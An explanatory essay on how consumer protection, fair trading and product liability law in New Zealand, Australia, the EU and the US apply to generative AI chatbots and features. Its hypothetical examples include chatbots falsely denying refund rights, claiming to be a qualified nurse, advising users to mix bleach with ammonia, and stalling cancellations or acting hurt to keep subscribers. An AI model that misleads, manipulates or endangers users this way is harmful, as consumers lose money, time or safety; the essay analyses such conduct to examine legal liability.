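# Applying consumer product safety and fair trading law to generative AI features

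## Which consumer laws apply and what each one requires

Generative AI features are chatbots, assistants, summaries and image tools that produce new text or images for consumers. Some companies sell them as standalone subscriptions, and others build them into shop websites, office software or fridges. Consumer law governs what businesses may tell customers, what quality they must supply, and who pays when a product does harm. Legislatures wrote most of it before these features existed (New Zealand's two main statutes date from 1986 and 1993, Australia's from 2010), and lawyers, regulators and consumer groups disagree about how well it fits output that nobody at the company wrote or checked.

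Consumer NZ's *Artificial intelligence* (Pratley, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a customer whose new shorts arrive from an online shop with a ripped seam. The shop's AI chatbot tells her that she has no right to a refund, repair or replacement. That answer is wrong in New Zealand, and it is a hallucination, a false output that the system presents as fact. Five kinds of law apply to her situation, or would if the facts were slightly different.

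### Five kinds of law

The chatbot's answer falls under the law of misleading conduct. New Zealand's *Fair Trading Act 1986* (FTA; Parliamentary Counsel Office, 1986) forbids anyone in trade to engage in conduct that misleads or is likely to mislead. Section 13(i) separately prohibits false statements about a consumer's rights and remedies and specifically mentions the statutory guarantees, so the chatbot's sentence is close to a standard example of a breach. Nobody has to prove that the shop meant to deceive. Likewise, a business that acts honestly and reasonably can still breach the Australian prohibition, according to the Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025).

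Fault does matter in a criminal prosecution. A breach of section 13 is an offence, with a fine of up to NZ$600,000 for a company. A defendant can plead a reasonable mistake, or a cause beyond its control if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Pratley worries that the shop could say the chatbot was beyond its reasonable control, and that nobody would then be responsible. That worry has some force in a prosecution. But section 44 of the FTA allows those two defences only in prosecutions, while it allows certain others, such as the one for publishers of advertisements, in civil claims as well. On that wording, the shop could not use either defence against a customer who sues for her own loss.

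She can also take her own claim to the Disputes Tribunal, for up to NZ$60,000, within three years of discovering the loss. The Commerce Commission, the regulator, prosecutes traders and seeks injunctions, but it cannot act for an individual in her own dispute, according to Consumer Protection, the New Zealand government's advice service. The tribunal can order compensation, a refund or a repair, or declare a contract void. Compensation covers loss from the misleading conduct, such as the price of a second pair of shorts that she bought because she believed the chatbot.

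Her right to a remedy for the ripped pair comes from the consumer guarantees, minimum standards that statute attaches to whatever a consumer acquires. The *Consumer Guarantees Act 1993* (CGA) requires goods to be of acceptable quality, which means fit for their common purposes, acceptable in appearance and finish, free from minor defects, safe and durable. The test is whether a reasonable consumer who knew about any hidden defects would find the goods acceptable, given the price, the packaging and what the supplier said about them. Goods must also match their description. They must suit any particular purpose the consumer made known to the supplier, unless the consumer did not rely, or could not reasonably have relied, on the supplier's skill or judgment.

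This law applies when a supplier provides goods or services to a consumer. For goods, the supplier owes a remedy for a fault even if it took care, as when a shop packed the shorts in good faith. For services, the main guarantee is what Consumer Protection calls "reasonable care and skill", a standard much closer to fault. This is one reason it matters whether an AI feature is a good or a service. The consumer can claim against the supplier and, in some cases, the manufacturer. According to Pratley, the supplier usually chooses between repair, replacement and refund, but after a failure of substantial character the consumer can reject the goods and choose the remedy.

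These guarantees clearly cover the shorts and might also cover the chatbot. Under the CGA, a person acquires a service if she accepts it, and a supplier can owe her guarantees on it without a contract. So the customer can at least argue that the shop supplied her with a poor help service, even though she paid nothing for it.

Suppose next that the shop's terms of sale include a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's answers are for information only and that the shop accepts no responsibility for them. The law of unfair contract terms then applies. It covers standard form contracts, which a consumer can only take or leave. A term is unfair under the FTA if it would cause a significant imbalance in the parties' rights, would cause detriment to one of them, and is not reasonably necessary to protect the legitimate interests of the party it favours. The shop has to prove that the term is reasonably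 necessary, and its intentions are irrelevant. The statute's examples of suspect terms include one that limits a party's right to sue and one that lets a party unilaterally change the characteristics of the goods or services. The second looks much like a clause that lets an AI company swap the model behind a subscription whenever it likes.

Only the Commission can ask a New Zealand court to declare a term in an ordinary consumer contract unfair, so a customer who thinks a term is unfair has to ask the Commission to apply. According to the Australian Treasury, Australian courts can impose substantial penalties as well as declare a term unfair.

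The remaining two kinds need an injury, or the risk of one. Suppose the customer asks how to get a stain out of the shorts and the chatbot tells her to mix bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas. Product safety regulation is the public-law response to such a danger. A New Zealand minister can set safety standards by regulation, ban goods that "will or may cause injury", and order a recall if the supplier has not taken satisfactory action itself. The risk can come from foreseeable misuse as well as proper use, and the minister can act even if no one has been hurt or careless. Consumers do not start this process, although a recall order can require the supplier to repair, replace or refund. The product safety standards listed in *Fair Trading Act changes*, a page from MBIE, the ministry responsible for the statute, cover everyday goods: baby walkers, children's nightwear, toys, cigarette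 lighters, cots, ladders and pedal bicycles.

In Australia, product liability law lets a person injured by a product claim compensation from the manufacturer if the product had a safety defect, meaning it was not as safe as people are generally entitled to expect. The injured person must prove the defect and the harm it caused, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer has some statutory defences. Other people who lose money because of the injury can also claim, and the regulator can bring a representative action. New Zealand has no real counterpart. Its public accident compensation scheme pays for most physical injuries regardless of fault and in exchange bars most lawsuits for compensatory damages, so a person injured by a product there deals mainly with the scheme.

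### Where each law sits

Australia puts all five in the Australian Consumer Law (ACL), a schedule to the *Competition and Consumer Act 2010* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). The Act's contents list shows them ranging from misleading conduct in section 18 to manufacturers' liability in sections 138 to 150. Other jurisdictions spread them across several legal instruments.

| Kind of law | New Zealand | Australia | European Union | United States |
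|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading conduct | FTA ss 9–14 | ACL ss 18, 29–34 | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | FTC Act s 5; state deceptive-practices laws |
| Consumer guarantees | CGA Parts 1 and 4 | ACL ss 51–62 | Digital Content Directive; Sale of Goods Directive | State warranty law; Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act |
| Unfair contract terms | FTA ss 26A, 46H–46M | ACL ss 23–28A | Unfair Contract Terms Directive | State unconscionability rules |
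| Product safety regulation | FTA ss 29–36 | ACL ss 104–132A | General Product Safety Regulation | Consumer Product Safety Act |
| Product liability | No general statute; CGA claims against manufacturers; accident compensation | ACL ss 138–150 | Product Liability Directive (PLD) | State product liability law |

The European directives apply through the national laws of the member states. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers the ripped shorts case almost exactly, because it prohibits traders from misleading consumers about their right to replacement or reimbursement. The Digital Content Directive requires software and digital services to match the contract and what consumers can reasonably expect, and it can apply where the consumer provides personal data instead of paying money. The new Product Liability Directive (PLD) names software as a product and covers products that reach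 the market after 9 December 2026.

In the United States, both federal and state law apply. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, but only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it, so customers must rely on their state's deceptive-practices law. State law also supplies the warranty that goods are of ordinary merchantable quality. In many states a shop can exclude that warranty by selling goods "as is". Whether an output misleads therefore depends on the local law it describes, and the chatbot's answer about the shorts, which is false in Auckland, could be accurate in parts of the United States.

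A New Zealand bill would raise the maximum penalty for a company that misleads consumers from NZ$600,000 to the greatest of NZ$5 million, three times its gain, or the value of the transactions. It would also move most breaches from criminal to civil liability, according to MBIE. The bill was still at its second reading on 23 November 2026, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Fair Trading Amendment Bill* (2026). Australia has gone further by banning unfair trading practices from 1 July 2027. Jacobson, in *Unfair trading practices ban passed by Parliament*, describes these as conduct that manipulates a consumer and causes or is likely to cause detriment. A chatbot that wears customers down without telling them anything false might fall under that ban.

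### Provider and deployer

An answer like the one about the shorts usually involves two businesses. The provider develops the AI model or sells the AI service. The deployer, here the shop, offers a provider's AI to its own customers. Sometimes there is no deployer. For example, a person who subscribes to ChatGPT deals directly with its provider, OpenAI.

In an example from the Australian Treasury, a small business pays a large AI supplier $1,000 a month for a customer service chatbot, and the chatbot misleads customers. The small business is liable to its customers for the misleading conduct. It may then recover from the supplier if the malfunction also breached the guarantee that the service was fit for its purpose. The small business can rely on this guarantee because Australian consumer guarantees also cover business purchases costing less than $100,000, with some exceptions.

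A New Zealand shop would probably be worse off. The CGA's definition of a consumer has no such price threshold. It covers people who acquire goods or services of a kind ordinarily acquired for personal, domestic or household use, and a customer-support chatbot hardly fits that description. The shop would have to rely on its contract with the provider, which the provider most likely drafted. Two deployers with the same chatbot and the same customer complaints could therefore bear quite different shares of the cost, depending on whether they trade in Australia or New Zealand.

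### Claims about an AI feature and claims by it

The other distinction concerns who wrote the misleading words. In Pratley's example of a claim about an AI feature, a developer says that its model can generate images and text, but the buyer finds that it generates only text. She expects such cases to be fairly easy because the FTA prohibits misleading conduct whatever the subject. That seems right, since a person at the company approved the claim and could have checked it first. Section 12A of the FTA also requires traders to have reasonable grounds for a claim when they make it, whether or not it turns out to be true, though only the Commission can enforce that rule. Misleading claims written by people include AI washing, which means overstating how much AI a product uses or what that AI can do.

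The chatbot's refusal of a refund for the shorts is a claim by an AI feature. No one at the shop wrote it, perhaps no one there has ever seen it, and the next customer with the same question may get the right answer. Legal terms that fit advertisements easily are harder to apply here. It is unclear whether the shop "made a representation" when its chatbot composed one, or what would count as reasonable grounds for a statement the shop did not know was coming. Most of the real disagreement about consumer law and AI concerns claims of this sort.

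Claims about an AI and claims by an AI are not always separate. A chatbot that tells a user it is a qualified nurse is an AI making a claim about itself. What a business says about its chatbot also affects what the chatbot's answers lead people to believe. The Australian Treasury gives the example of a shop whose chatbot recommends appliances from the shop's own range. The chatbot does not necessarily mislead customers by failing to mention a rival's lower price, but the shop may well mislead them if it lets them expect a comparison across all businesses and the chatbot doesn't provide one. Everything the chatbot says in that example could be true. Misleading conduct therefore overlaps with hallucination but does not require it, and some hallucinations, such as a wrong date for a battle, may cause no loss for a court to compensate.

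### Three positions

Some argue that existing consumer law is enough, because its broad prohibitions and guarantees apply to any technology and need at most some clarification. Others argue that legislatures must rewrite liability rules for software, because rules made for physical goods don't suit a product that is intangible, changes after sale and makes it hard for an injured person to prove what went wrong. A third group argues that liability for output should stay narrow, because no provider can rule out every false answer and broad liability would discourage useful tools and restrict the flow of information.

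Opinions differ on whether an AI feature is a good, a service or a product, because each carries different duties. They also differ on whether the deployer or the provider should be responsible for a false output, and on how far a warning that "AI can make mistakes" protects either of them. The sharpest disagreement may be over whether safety rules designed for products such as cots and cigarette lighters can apply to words that endanger or distress the person who reads them.

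## The view that existing law already covers AI output

People who think existing consumer law is enough point to the general terms in which legislatures wrote it. The rule against misleading customers does not mention shop assistants, catalogues or websites, so no one has to amend it when a shop starts using a chatbot. The Australian Treasury made the fullest official case for this view in October 2025, in the final report of its review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law (ACL). Treasury describes the ACL as "economy-wide, principles-based and technology-agnostic" and regards that breadth as a key strength.

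The Treasury admits that under broad standards, a business with a new kind of product can't look up exactly what "acceptable quality" requires. A detailed rulebook would be clearer for a while, but gaps would appear as the market changed. Under a broad standard, courts work out the details case by case, and consumers learn what to expect as the product becomes familiar. Fair competition is another reason to apply existing law to AI output. If a shop is liable for what its staff tell customers, a rival should not escape liability by replacing its staff with software.

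The UK government takes the same view in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which covers AI systems that carry out tasks for a business. It says businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent.

Courts have already applied consumer law to automated output. The Treasury cites a case that the national regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), brought against the hotel comparison site Trivago. Trivago had to pay penalties because an algorithm's outputs misled consumers. That algorithm ranked hotel offers rather than composing sentences, so the case leaves some of the harder questions about chatbots unanswered.

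### How the Treasury reviewed the law

In its 2024–25 Budget, the Australian government put $39.9 million over five years into AI policy, including work to "clarify and strengthen existing laws". The Treasury's review was part of that work, so it started with Australia's existing statutes. The government had not ruled out new rules, and in September 2024 another department was consulting on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI.

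The Treasury published a discussion paper on 15 October 2024, took submissions for four weeks and held two roundtables. As Massey explained in *AI and Consumer Law* (2024), the paper asked how guarantees of quality apply to a product that keeps changing after purchase, and how to divide liability between developers, manufacturers and suppliers. A year later the Treasury reached six findings:

1. The ACL's broad protections are generally well adapted to the risks that AI poses to consumers.
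2. Uncertainty about whether an AI product is a good or a service makes the law harder to apply. Parliament could expand the list of things that the ACL expressly calls goods, and regulators could update their guidance.
3. The ACL's remedies and liability rules remain appropriate, though a clearer definition of "manufacturer" may help businesses in the AI supply chain.
4. Manufacturers' defences remain broadly appropriate, but may need technical changes for products that the manufacturer still controls after sale.
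5. AI does not call for new ACCC powers.
6. Australians have protections similar to those in the EU, the UK and Singapore, and in some cases better ones.

Three of the six suggest amendments, most of which would state explicitly what the Treasury thinks the law already means.

A consultation like this is a reasonable way to learn which provisions confuse people and which reforms they would resist. It can't show how often chatbots mislead customers or how much customers lose as a result, and the report contains no chatbot tests or complaint counts. The Treasury describes opinion with phrases like "most stakeholders" and "a small number", usually without figures, so readers can't tell by how much businesses outnumbered consumer groups.

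Many of the Treasury's conclusions rest on a lack of evidence. It found no evidence to justify a separate legal category for digital products, a mandatory safety standard for AI goods or new powers for the ACCC. But a four-week call for submissions was unlikely to produce much evidence about products that few courts had considered. The Treasury itself says that courts have rarely interpreted some parts of the ACL.

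The report does include general figures on consumer outcomes from the 2023 Australian Consumer Survey. Among people who had recently had a problem with a purchase and taken action, 31% had not yet had it resolved. A third of the other 69% were unhappy with the result, so about 54% overall had either no resolution or an unsatisfactory one. The figures aren't specific to AI, and the Treasury expects that penalties for refusing remedies will improve outcomes. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a consumer who is legally entitled to a refund for a misleading chatbot will get one.

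The sixth finding also compares statutes and does not cover how often people in each country obtain a remedy. One difference is that British traders could defend themselves against a charge of misleading consumers by showing due diligence, whereas Australian businesses have no such defence to the general prohibition. The Australian rule is stricter, and some respondents to the Treasury thought it too strict for AI.

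### Hallucination and the no-fault rule

They argued that AI systems are prone to hallucinate no matter what the business does. If honesty and care are no defence, businesses, especially small ones, may decide not to use AI at all.

The Treasury replied that hallucination "does not warrant a re-examination" of liability without intent, which it considers fundamental to Australian consumer protection. All businesses have to assess whether their systems might mislead someone and make sure that the technology they use is fit for its purpose.

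There are good arguments for this view. A wrong answer about refunds costs the customer the same whether it came from a dishonest clerk, a careless one or a hallucinating chatbot. The business also decides whether to use a chatbot, which questions it may answer and when a person should take over, while the customer controls none of this. A defence of reasonable care would leave the customer with the loss when nobody at the business was at fault.

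The reply is weaker as a finding, however. The Treasury had placed the "fundamental principles" of consumer law outside the review's scope, so the no-fault rule was never really open to revision. The reply also includes no estimate of how many businesses the rule deters. It is a defensible statement of policy, but the review's evidence neither confirms nor refutes it.

It uses the example of the firm with the $1,000-a-month chatbot to address the worry about small businesses. The firm has to answer to the customers the chatbot misled, but it is also a consumer, because the chatbot's cost of $12,000 a year is well below the $100,000 limit for business purchases. It can therefore seek a remedy from the supplier if the malfunction breached the guarantee of fitness for purpose.

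That last condition is hard to apply. A chatbot that tells every customer that delivery is free, when it isn't, is plainly unfit for customer service. But if the chatbot answers several hundred questions correctly and then invents a refund rule, the supplier can say that all such products make occasional mistakes and that it never promised otherwise. The Treasury doesn't say how many errors would make a chatbot unfit, and there is no obvious benchmark.

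Even a firm that proves its case may recover little. Section 64A of the ACL lets a supplier of business services limit its liability for a breached guarantee to supplying the service again or paying for someone else to do so, unless the buyer shows that the limit is unfair or unreasonable. Another month of chatbot access would not cover the compensation the firm had paid to misled customers. The Treasury accepts that small firms are often poorly placed to check an AI system before they buy it, yet they compensate customers first and then have to pursue a much larger supplier.

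### The New Zealand regulator's guidance

New Zealand has no statute specific to AI, so the New Zealand Commerce Commission used the Fair Trading Act to assess the harm AI might do to consumers in its 2025 paper, *Navigating the rise of AI*. The Commission warned that businesses could unintentionally publish false AI-generated content, and cited a Canadian tribunal that had held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong answer about fares. The New Zealand government's general advice on AI also lists the Fair Trading Act and the Consumer Guarantees Act among the laws businesses must follow, according to Duncan Cotterill's *New Zealand releases 'Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses'*.

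On 18 November 2026 the Commission went further by publishing guidance on how the FTA applies to businesses that use AI. Its deputy chair, Anne Callinan, said that "the business remains accountable for the outcome" whether a person, an algorithm or an AI system makes a decision. According to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026), the Commission applies this to chatbot answers and to AI-generated product descriptions, images and reviews, including output from tools that a business buys from someone else. A shop can be responsible under the FTA if its chatbot promises a refund policy that the shop does not offer.

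Traders must have reasonable grounds for what they claim, and the Commission also warns that "AI output alone is not necessarily evidence that a claim is true." News Wire gives the example of a café owner who asks an AI tool for a menu description. If the tool writes that the eggs are free range, she still needs to know that they are. She can check a menu before she prints it, but this is harder with a live chatbot because the customer is usually the first person to see the answer.

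The Commission recommends that businesses test their chatbots regularly, train staff, and keep records that support the claims they make. A business that followed this advice would have evidence for a due diligence defence if the Commission prosecuted it. The same records would help it much less against a customer suing for her own loss, because the FTA limits that defence to prosecutions.

The New Zealand Commerce Commission says that it does not regulate AI systems as such but looks at their effects on consumers, competition and markets. A shop therefore does not need approval to launch a chatbot. The Commission's *Q and As AI webinar* explains that the Fair Trading Act (FTA) deals with conduct after it has occurred, while newer AI laws tend to set rules in advance. Acting afterwards may be good enough for a wrong answer about a refund, because the shop can pay the money back. It is less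 adequate when one faulty system gives thousands of customers the same wrong answer before anyone complains.

The guidance is also only the regulator's reading of the law, and a court may read it differently. According to Xinhua's *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026), the guidance explains the FTA and the Commerce Act, which is competition law, so it doesn't settle how the CGA's guarantees apply to an AI system that keeps changing. Massey thought this was unclear in 2024. Callinan said that policymakers and regulators would keep considering whether they need further tools, according to Mitchell's *New Zealand warns businesses AI won't shift legal risk* (2026).

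### Objections to the Treasury's view

Some respondents to the Treasury thought the ACL had real gaps. One objection concerned chatbots that mislead without saying anything false. Proving that a chatbot left something out, or nudged a customer towards a poor judgement, is harder than proving that it misstated a fact. The Treasury agreed that this could be hard to prove but considered the burden on consumers fair. A business does not have to volunteer every useful fact, and no one can reasonably expect it to disclose what it did not know. This reasoning seems right for a shop chatbot with no access to rivals' prices, but less convincing for advertising that adapts to each person, because the consumer may never learn what other people saw.

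A second group doubted that the consumer guarantees set a usable standard. Most people know roughly what a fridge should do but have much less idea how accurate an AI assistant should be, and the quality of its output depends partly on what they ask it. The Treasury expects this uncertainty to shrink as people get used to the products and courts decide more cases. Perhaps it will, but AI companies keep replacing the models behind their products, so expectations may take longer to settle than they did for household appliances.

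A more practical problem was that a consumer who accepts a replacement, or a second supply of the service, may get the same fault again if it lies in the underlying algorithm. The Treasury answered that the ACL offers other remedies. After a major failure, the consumer can demand a refund for goods, or cancel a contract for services and seek her money back. A refund is probably enough for a $30 subscription, but it would not cover a large loss from relying on a bad answer. For that she needs damages, and the Treasury concedes that she may struggle to prove what caused her loss without technical information that only the business holds.

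Other submitters worried that an AI system can breach the law many times in a short period. Some wanted the ACCC to have powers like those of Australia's online safety regulator, which can order the removal of harmful material. The Treasury pointed to the ACCC's existing powers to seek injunctions and issue public warnings. However, an injunction requires a court, and a warning doesn't stop a system from operating. The Treasury also rejected, for now, a proposal to make Australia's voluntary AI safety standard mandatory. It thought the ACL might already cover some psychological harm, although no court has tested this.

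Several of the most difficult questions fell outside the review. The Treasury did not examine in detail whether all software should carry extra guarantees, such as a minimum period of security updates, or whether the burden of proof is too heavy for buyers of complex software. It also did not consider whether ministers should be able to set safety standards for a wider range of services. They can currently set them only for consumer goods and related services such as installation and repair, which could prevent them from setting standards for a chatbot if it is legally a service. The review also excluded the separate consumer protections for financial products, so its findings do not directly cover a bank's chatbot. It left discrimination and privacy to other laws, as the vast majority of respondents wanted.

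The Treasury was also less sure about AI agents. It had seen no evidence that the rules for attributing conduct and knowledge to companies fail when a company uses AI, but it accepted that agents might require further review. An agent that negotiates, buys or cancels on its own is a harder case than a chatbot that misstates a refund policy.

### What has happened to the suggested amendments

The Treasury's own amendments show no sign of having progressed. Its page on the review says only that federal, state and territory governments "will now consider the review's findings". Consumer affairs ministers had made AI a priority for 2025. A month after the report, they met to agree their priorities for 2026. The Australian Treasury's *Consumer Affairs Ministers renew commitment to protecting consumers* (2025) lists lithium-ion batteries, e-scooters and scams among these priorities, but not AI.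 The list also includes penalties for businesses that deny consumers the remedies they are due, which the Treasury expected to lead to more court decisions on the guarantees.

Parliament has since amended the ACL, but for a different purpose. The Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026) describes new rules on manipulation, hidden fees and subscriptions, but no change to the definition of "goods" or "manufacturer". The law therefore still appears to have the uncertainty that the Treasury called a barrier to applying it to new technology.

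### Australia's ban on unfair trading practices

The bill passed on 2 July 2026, and its general ban on unfair trading practices takes effect on 1 July 2027. The bill's history complicates the claim that existing law was enough. The ACCC had argued for years that some harmful practices did not "neatly fit under existing consumer laws", as quoted in LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers. A Law Council of Australia committee questioned whether there was any gap to fill, but Parliament sided with the ACCC. The Treasury's AI review had itself relied on this reform, then still a proposal, to strengthen consumers' protection against manipulation.

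The new ban is as technology-neutral as the old rules. It covers how a business behaves when it supplies or offers something to a consumer. The conduct must manipulate the consumer or unreasonably distort the setting in which she makes a decision, or be likely to do so. It must also cause her detriment, or be likely to.

The government's explanatory memorandum describes manipulation as wrongful interference that changes what a consumer does, against her interests. It need not involve dishonesty, but ordinary marketing does not count. Hunter and Ta's *'Don't be a jerk laws' introduced into Parliament* (2026) notes that the government dropped an earlier draft's requirement that the manipulation be unreasonable. Distortion includes obstructing a consumer who has already decided, for example, to seek a refund. Detriment can be financial, but wasted time is enough. According to DLA Piper's *Australia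 introduces new unfair trading practices laws, expanded drip pricing protections* (2026), the ban also covers conduct after a sale that affects a consumer's ability to use what she bought.

The main targets are "dark patterns", design features of websites and apps that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. The test is not limited to buttons and menus, so a chatbot could plausibly fall within it. The clearest case would be a subscription company that sends everyone who wants to cancel to a chatbot, which then changes the subject, offers discounts and asks the same question again. Although everything the chatbot says may be true, it still obstructs a decision the customer has made and wastes her time.

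A companion chatbot that acts hurt whenever a user tries to leave is a harder case. If the company designed it that way to keep the user paying, there is a strong argument that this is manipulation. The company would reply that the user chose an emotionally expressive product and is getting one. A court would then have to decide whether the interference was wrongful, and the explanatory memorandum offers little guidance on products whose appeal lies in the feelings they produce.

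The hardest case is a chatbot that pressures customers even though nobody designed it to. The New Zealand Commerce Commission observes that generative AI often reproduces dark patterns because they are common in the web pages used to train it. The Australian test doesn't require intent, which favours the consumer. But the memorandum describes dark patterns as tactics typically aimed at benefiting the supplier, so a business could argue that it had no tactic.

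Piper Alderman's *Detail of unfair trading practices prohibitions released* quotes the memorandum to the earlier draft, which accepted that one dark pattern might not breach the ban on its own. However, a chatbot can combine several in one conversation. The Law Council of Australia objected in *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026) that the ban has no materiality threshold, so a trivial detriment might be enough to breach it. Consumer groups instead complained that the draft concentrated on the sales process and neglected problems that arise after purchase, when most conversations with a companion chatbot take place.

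The ban does not apply to financial services, and it does not protect companies or people buying for a business. The small firm with the $1,000-a-month chatbot could not use the ban against its supplier, although the firm's own customers could use it against the firm. In July 2026 the government was consulting on similar protection for small businesses.

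## The view that liability rules must be rewritten for software

People who want new liability rules mostly accept that a chatbot's answer can breach the ban on misleading customers. But they think rules made for physical goods often leave an injured person unable to prove what went wrong or find a company that must pay for it.

Someone harmed by following a chatbot's dangerous advice has less evidence to show a court than someone who falls off a ladder with a broken rung. She has, at best, a copy of the conversation, while the company holds the test results, the safety filters and the record of changes to the model. If she asks the same question again, she may get a different answer. Even an expert with full access to the model might be unable to explain why it answered as it did. The Australian Treasury accepts that some models are extremely difficult to explain, and that the information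 a consumer needs may be valuable intellectual property.

Product liability has traditionally depended on whether the product was defective when the manufacturer supplied it. A ladder changes little after it leaves the factory, but an AI company can replace the model behind a subscription overnight, so a chatbot might be safe when a customer subscribes and dangerous three months later.

The EU's first product liability directive, from 1985, covered movable items and electricity but did not mention software. Lawyers disagreed about whether a program counted as a product, especially one that runs on a company's own servers. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive (PLD), lists uncertainty about the word "product" among the reasons for replacing the old law. It also mentions that injured people struggled to gather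 evidence about complex products.

### A separate class of digital products

Three Australian legal scholars, David Lindsay, Genevieve Wilkinson and Evana Wright, made a similar argument about consumer guarantees in a 2022 article on internet-connected household devices. They proposed a class of digital products with its own guarantees. Someone might want this for a connected doorbell because the doorbell is a good, its video storage looks more like a service, and the buyer needs both to work for years.

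A separate class would let Parliament write guarantees for problems that only software has. Consumer advocates told the Australian Treasury that buyers need continuing software updates, and some respondents wanted guarantees covering how long security updates last and whether software works with other products. For a generative AI feature, a guarantee might bar the company from switching to a less capable model during a paid subscription.

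Supporters of a separate category for digital products often pointed to the United Kingdom, where the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* treats "digital content" separately from goods and services. The Treasury replied that a third category would create another boundary to dispute, because courts would have to decide whether a whole transaction was a good, a service or a digital product. It cited Lindsay and his colleagues' own article on how awkward this is for connected devices in Britain. The Treasury prefers to expressly list digital products as goods.

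The boundary problem is real, but Parliament could avoid it by attaching software guarantees to anything that contains software. Nobody would then have to choose a single classification for the doorbell. The Treasury's amendment would settle some arguments about classification, but it would not give anyone a right to security updates.

### What the new EU directive covers

The EU rewrote its liability rules, at least for products that cause injury or damage. Under the Product Liability Directive (PLD), software is a product whether it is stored on a device, accessed over a network or run as a cloud service. The directive's recitals list AI systems as an example. Recitals are numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the binding articles.

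The PLD also covers a free chatbot if a company supplies it commercially. It excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into its own product is liable if the software makes the product defective.

Under Recital 13, information is not a product, so nobody can bring a claim under the PLD over the contents of an e-book or media file. Those works are fixed before anyone opens them, whereas a chatbot composes sentences on request. The European Parliament and Council did not specify whether such sentences are information or part of how the software behaves.

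The main defendant is the manufacturer, defined broadly to include anyone who develops a product, has it made, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their own name or trademark on it. The provider of an AI model or service would normally qualify, and a deployer might too if it puts its own brand on the provider's chatbot. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly concludes that companies selling AI agents under their own names are liable without fault for injuries, but not for lost money.

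A deployer can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it. Retraining a general model to give medical advice might be enough, because it changes the product's purpose and creates new risks. The maker of a physical product is liable for defects in an AI feature that it built in or authorised, such as a voice assistant in a fridge. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

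Many large AI companies are outside the EU, so the PLD also covers importers and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, a company that handles warehousing and dispatch can be liable, but this is little help with a chatbot, which is not stored or shipped. A distributor is liable only if nobody can identify one of these companies in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. It is unclear who imports a chatbot that people use directly through a foreign company's website.

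Under the PLD, people can claim compensation for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for the loss of data they did not use professionally and for damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the old €500 deductible for property damage disappears. Companies cannot claim under the directive.

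The PLD's largest omission for chatbot users is purely financial loss. A person who misses a refund or pays too much tax because of a false answer gets no compensation under the PLD, and neither does someone whose only complaint is discrimination or a breach of privacy. They have to rely on other laws. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent, and the PLD would not change that. However, a company cannot use its terms of service to limit what it owes an injured person under the directive.

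### How a court would judge a defect

The PLD's test for a defect is much like Australia's, except that a product is also defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. Courts apply the test from the point of view of the public at large, so one user's unusually high expectations don't count. They consider how the company presents the product, its reasonably foreseeable uses and its intended users. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children.

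The most important new factor for AI is the effect of a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A provider can therefore be liable for a harmful answer even if nobody programmed it.

The PLD sets no error rate above which a chatbot is defective, and its wording about safety expectations leaves room for two approaches. A court could treat a dangerous answer like a bottle that explodes, for which the maker is liable even if it is one bottle in a million. Alternatively, it could treat mistakes as a known limit of the technology and ask whether the provider could reasonably have designed a safer system. The first approach would make providers liable for rare errors they could not prevent, and the second would bring back something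 close to a negligence test.

Two smaller rules could matter because AI companies often release new versions. A better model does not by itself prove that the previous one was defective. But recital 30 allows a court to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The recital is meant for products such as life-sustaining medical devices. If courts extended it to software, a ruling on one version of a model could help everyone that version injured.

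### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the PLD gives her access to the company's evidence and lets the court presume some of what she can't prove.

To get the evidence, she must first show enough facts to make her claim plausible. The company must then disclose the relevant material it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The company may also have to compile new documents from what it already has, which helps when the evidence is spread across several million lines of logs. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) calls these disclosure rules a significant change in countries where claimants have traditionally had little access to the other side's documents. The company can also ask for her evidence, such as the rest of her conversation.

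National law still governs disclosure by anyone who is not a party to the case. If a claimant sues only the deployer, the deployer may have very little to disclose, because the provider holds the model and the test results.

A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of damage.
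- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If a claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

If a case is so complex that the claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link after disclosure, she only has to show that it is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulties. She does not have to explain how the AI system works or how its workings make her case harder to prove. The company can try to rebut every presumption.

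The fallback helps more in some countries than in others. According to Recital 48, national courts often require a high degree of probability. A standard of "likely" is clearly easier to meet in those courts, but it may be close to the existing standard in courts that already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities.

### Defences and time limits

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The PLD largely removes this defence for software, because it excludes defects caused by software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, where the cause is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has this control if it can still send updates, as the manufacturers of nearly all chatbots can.

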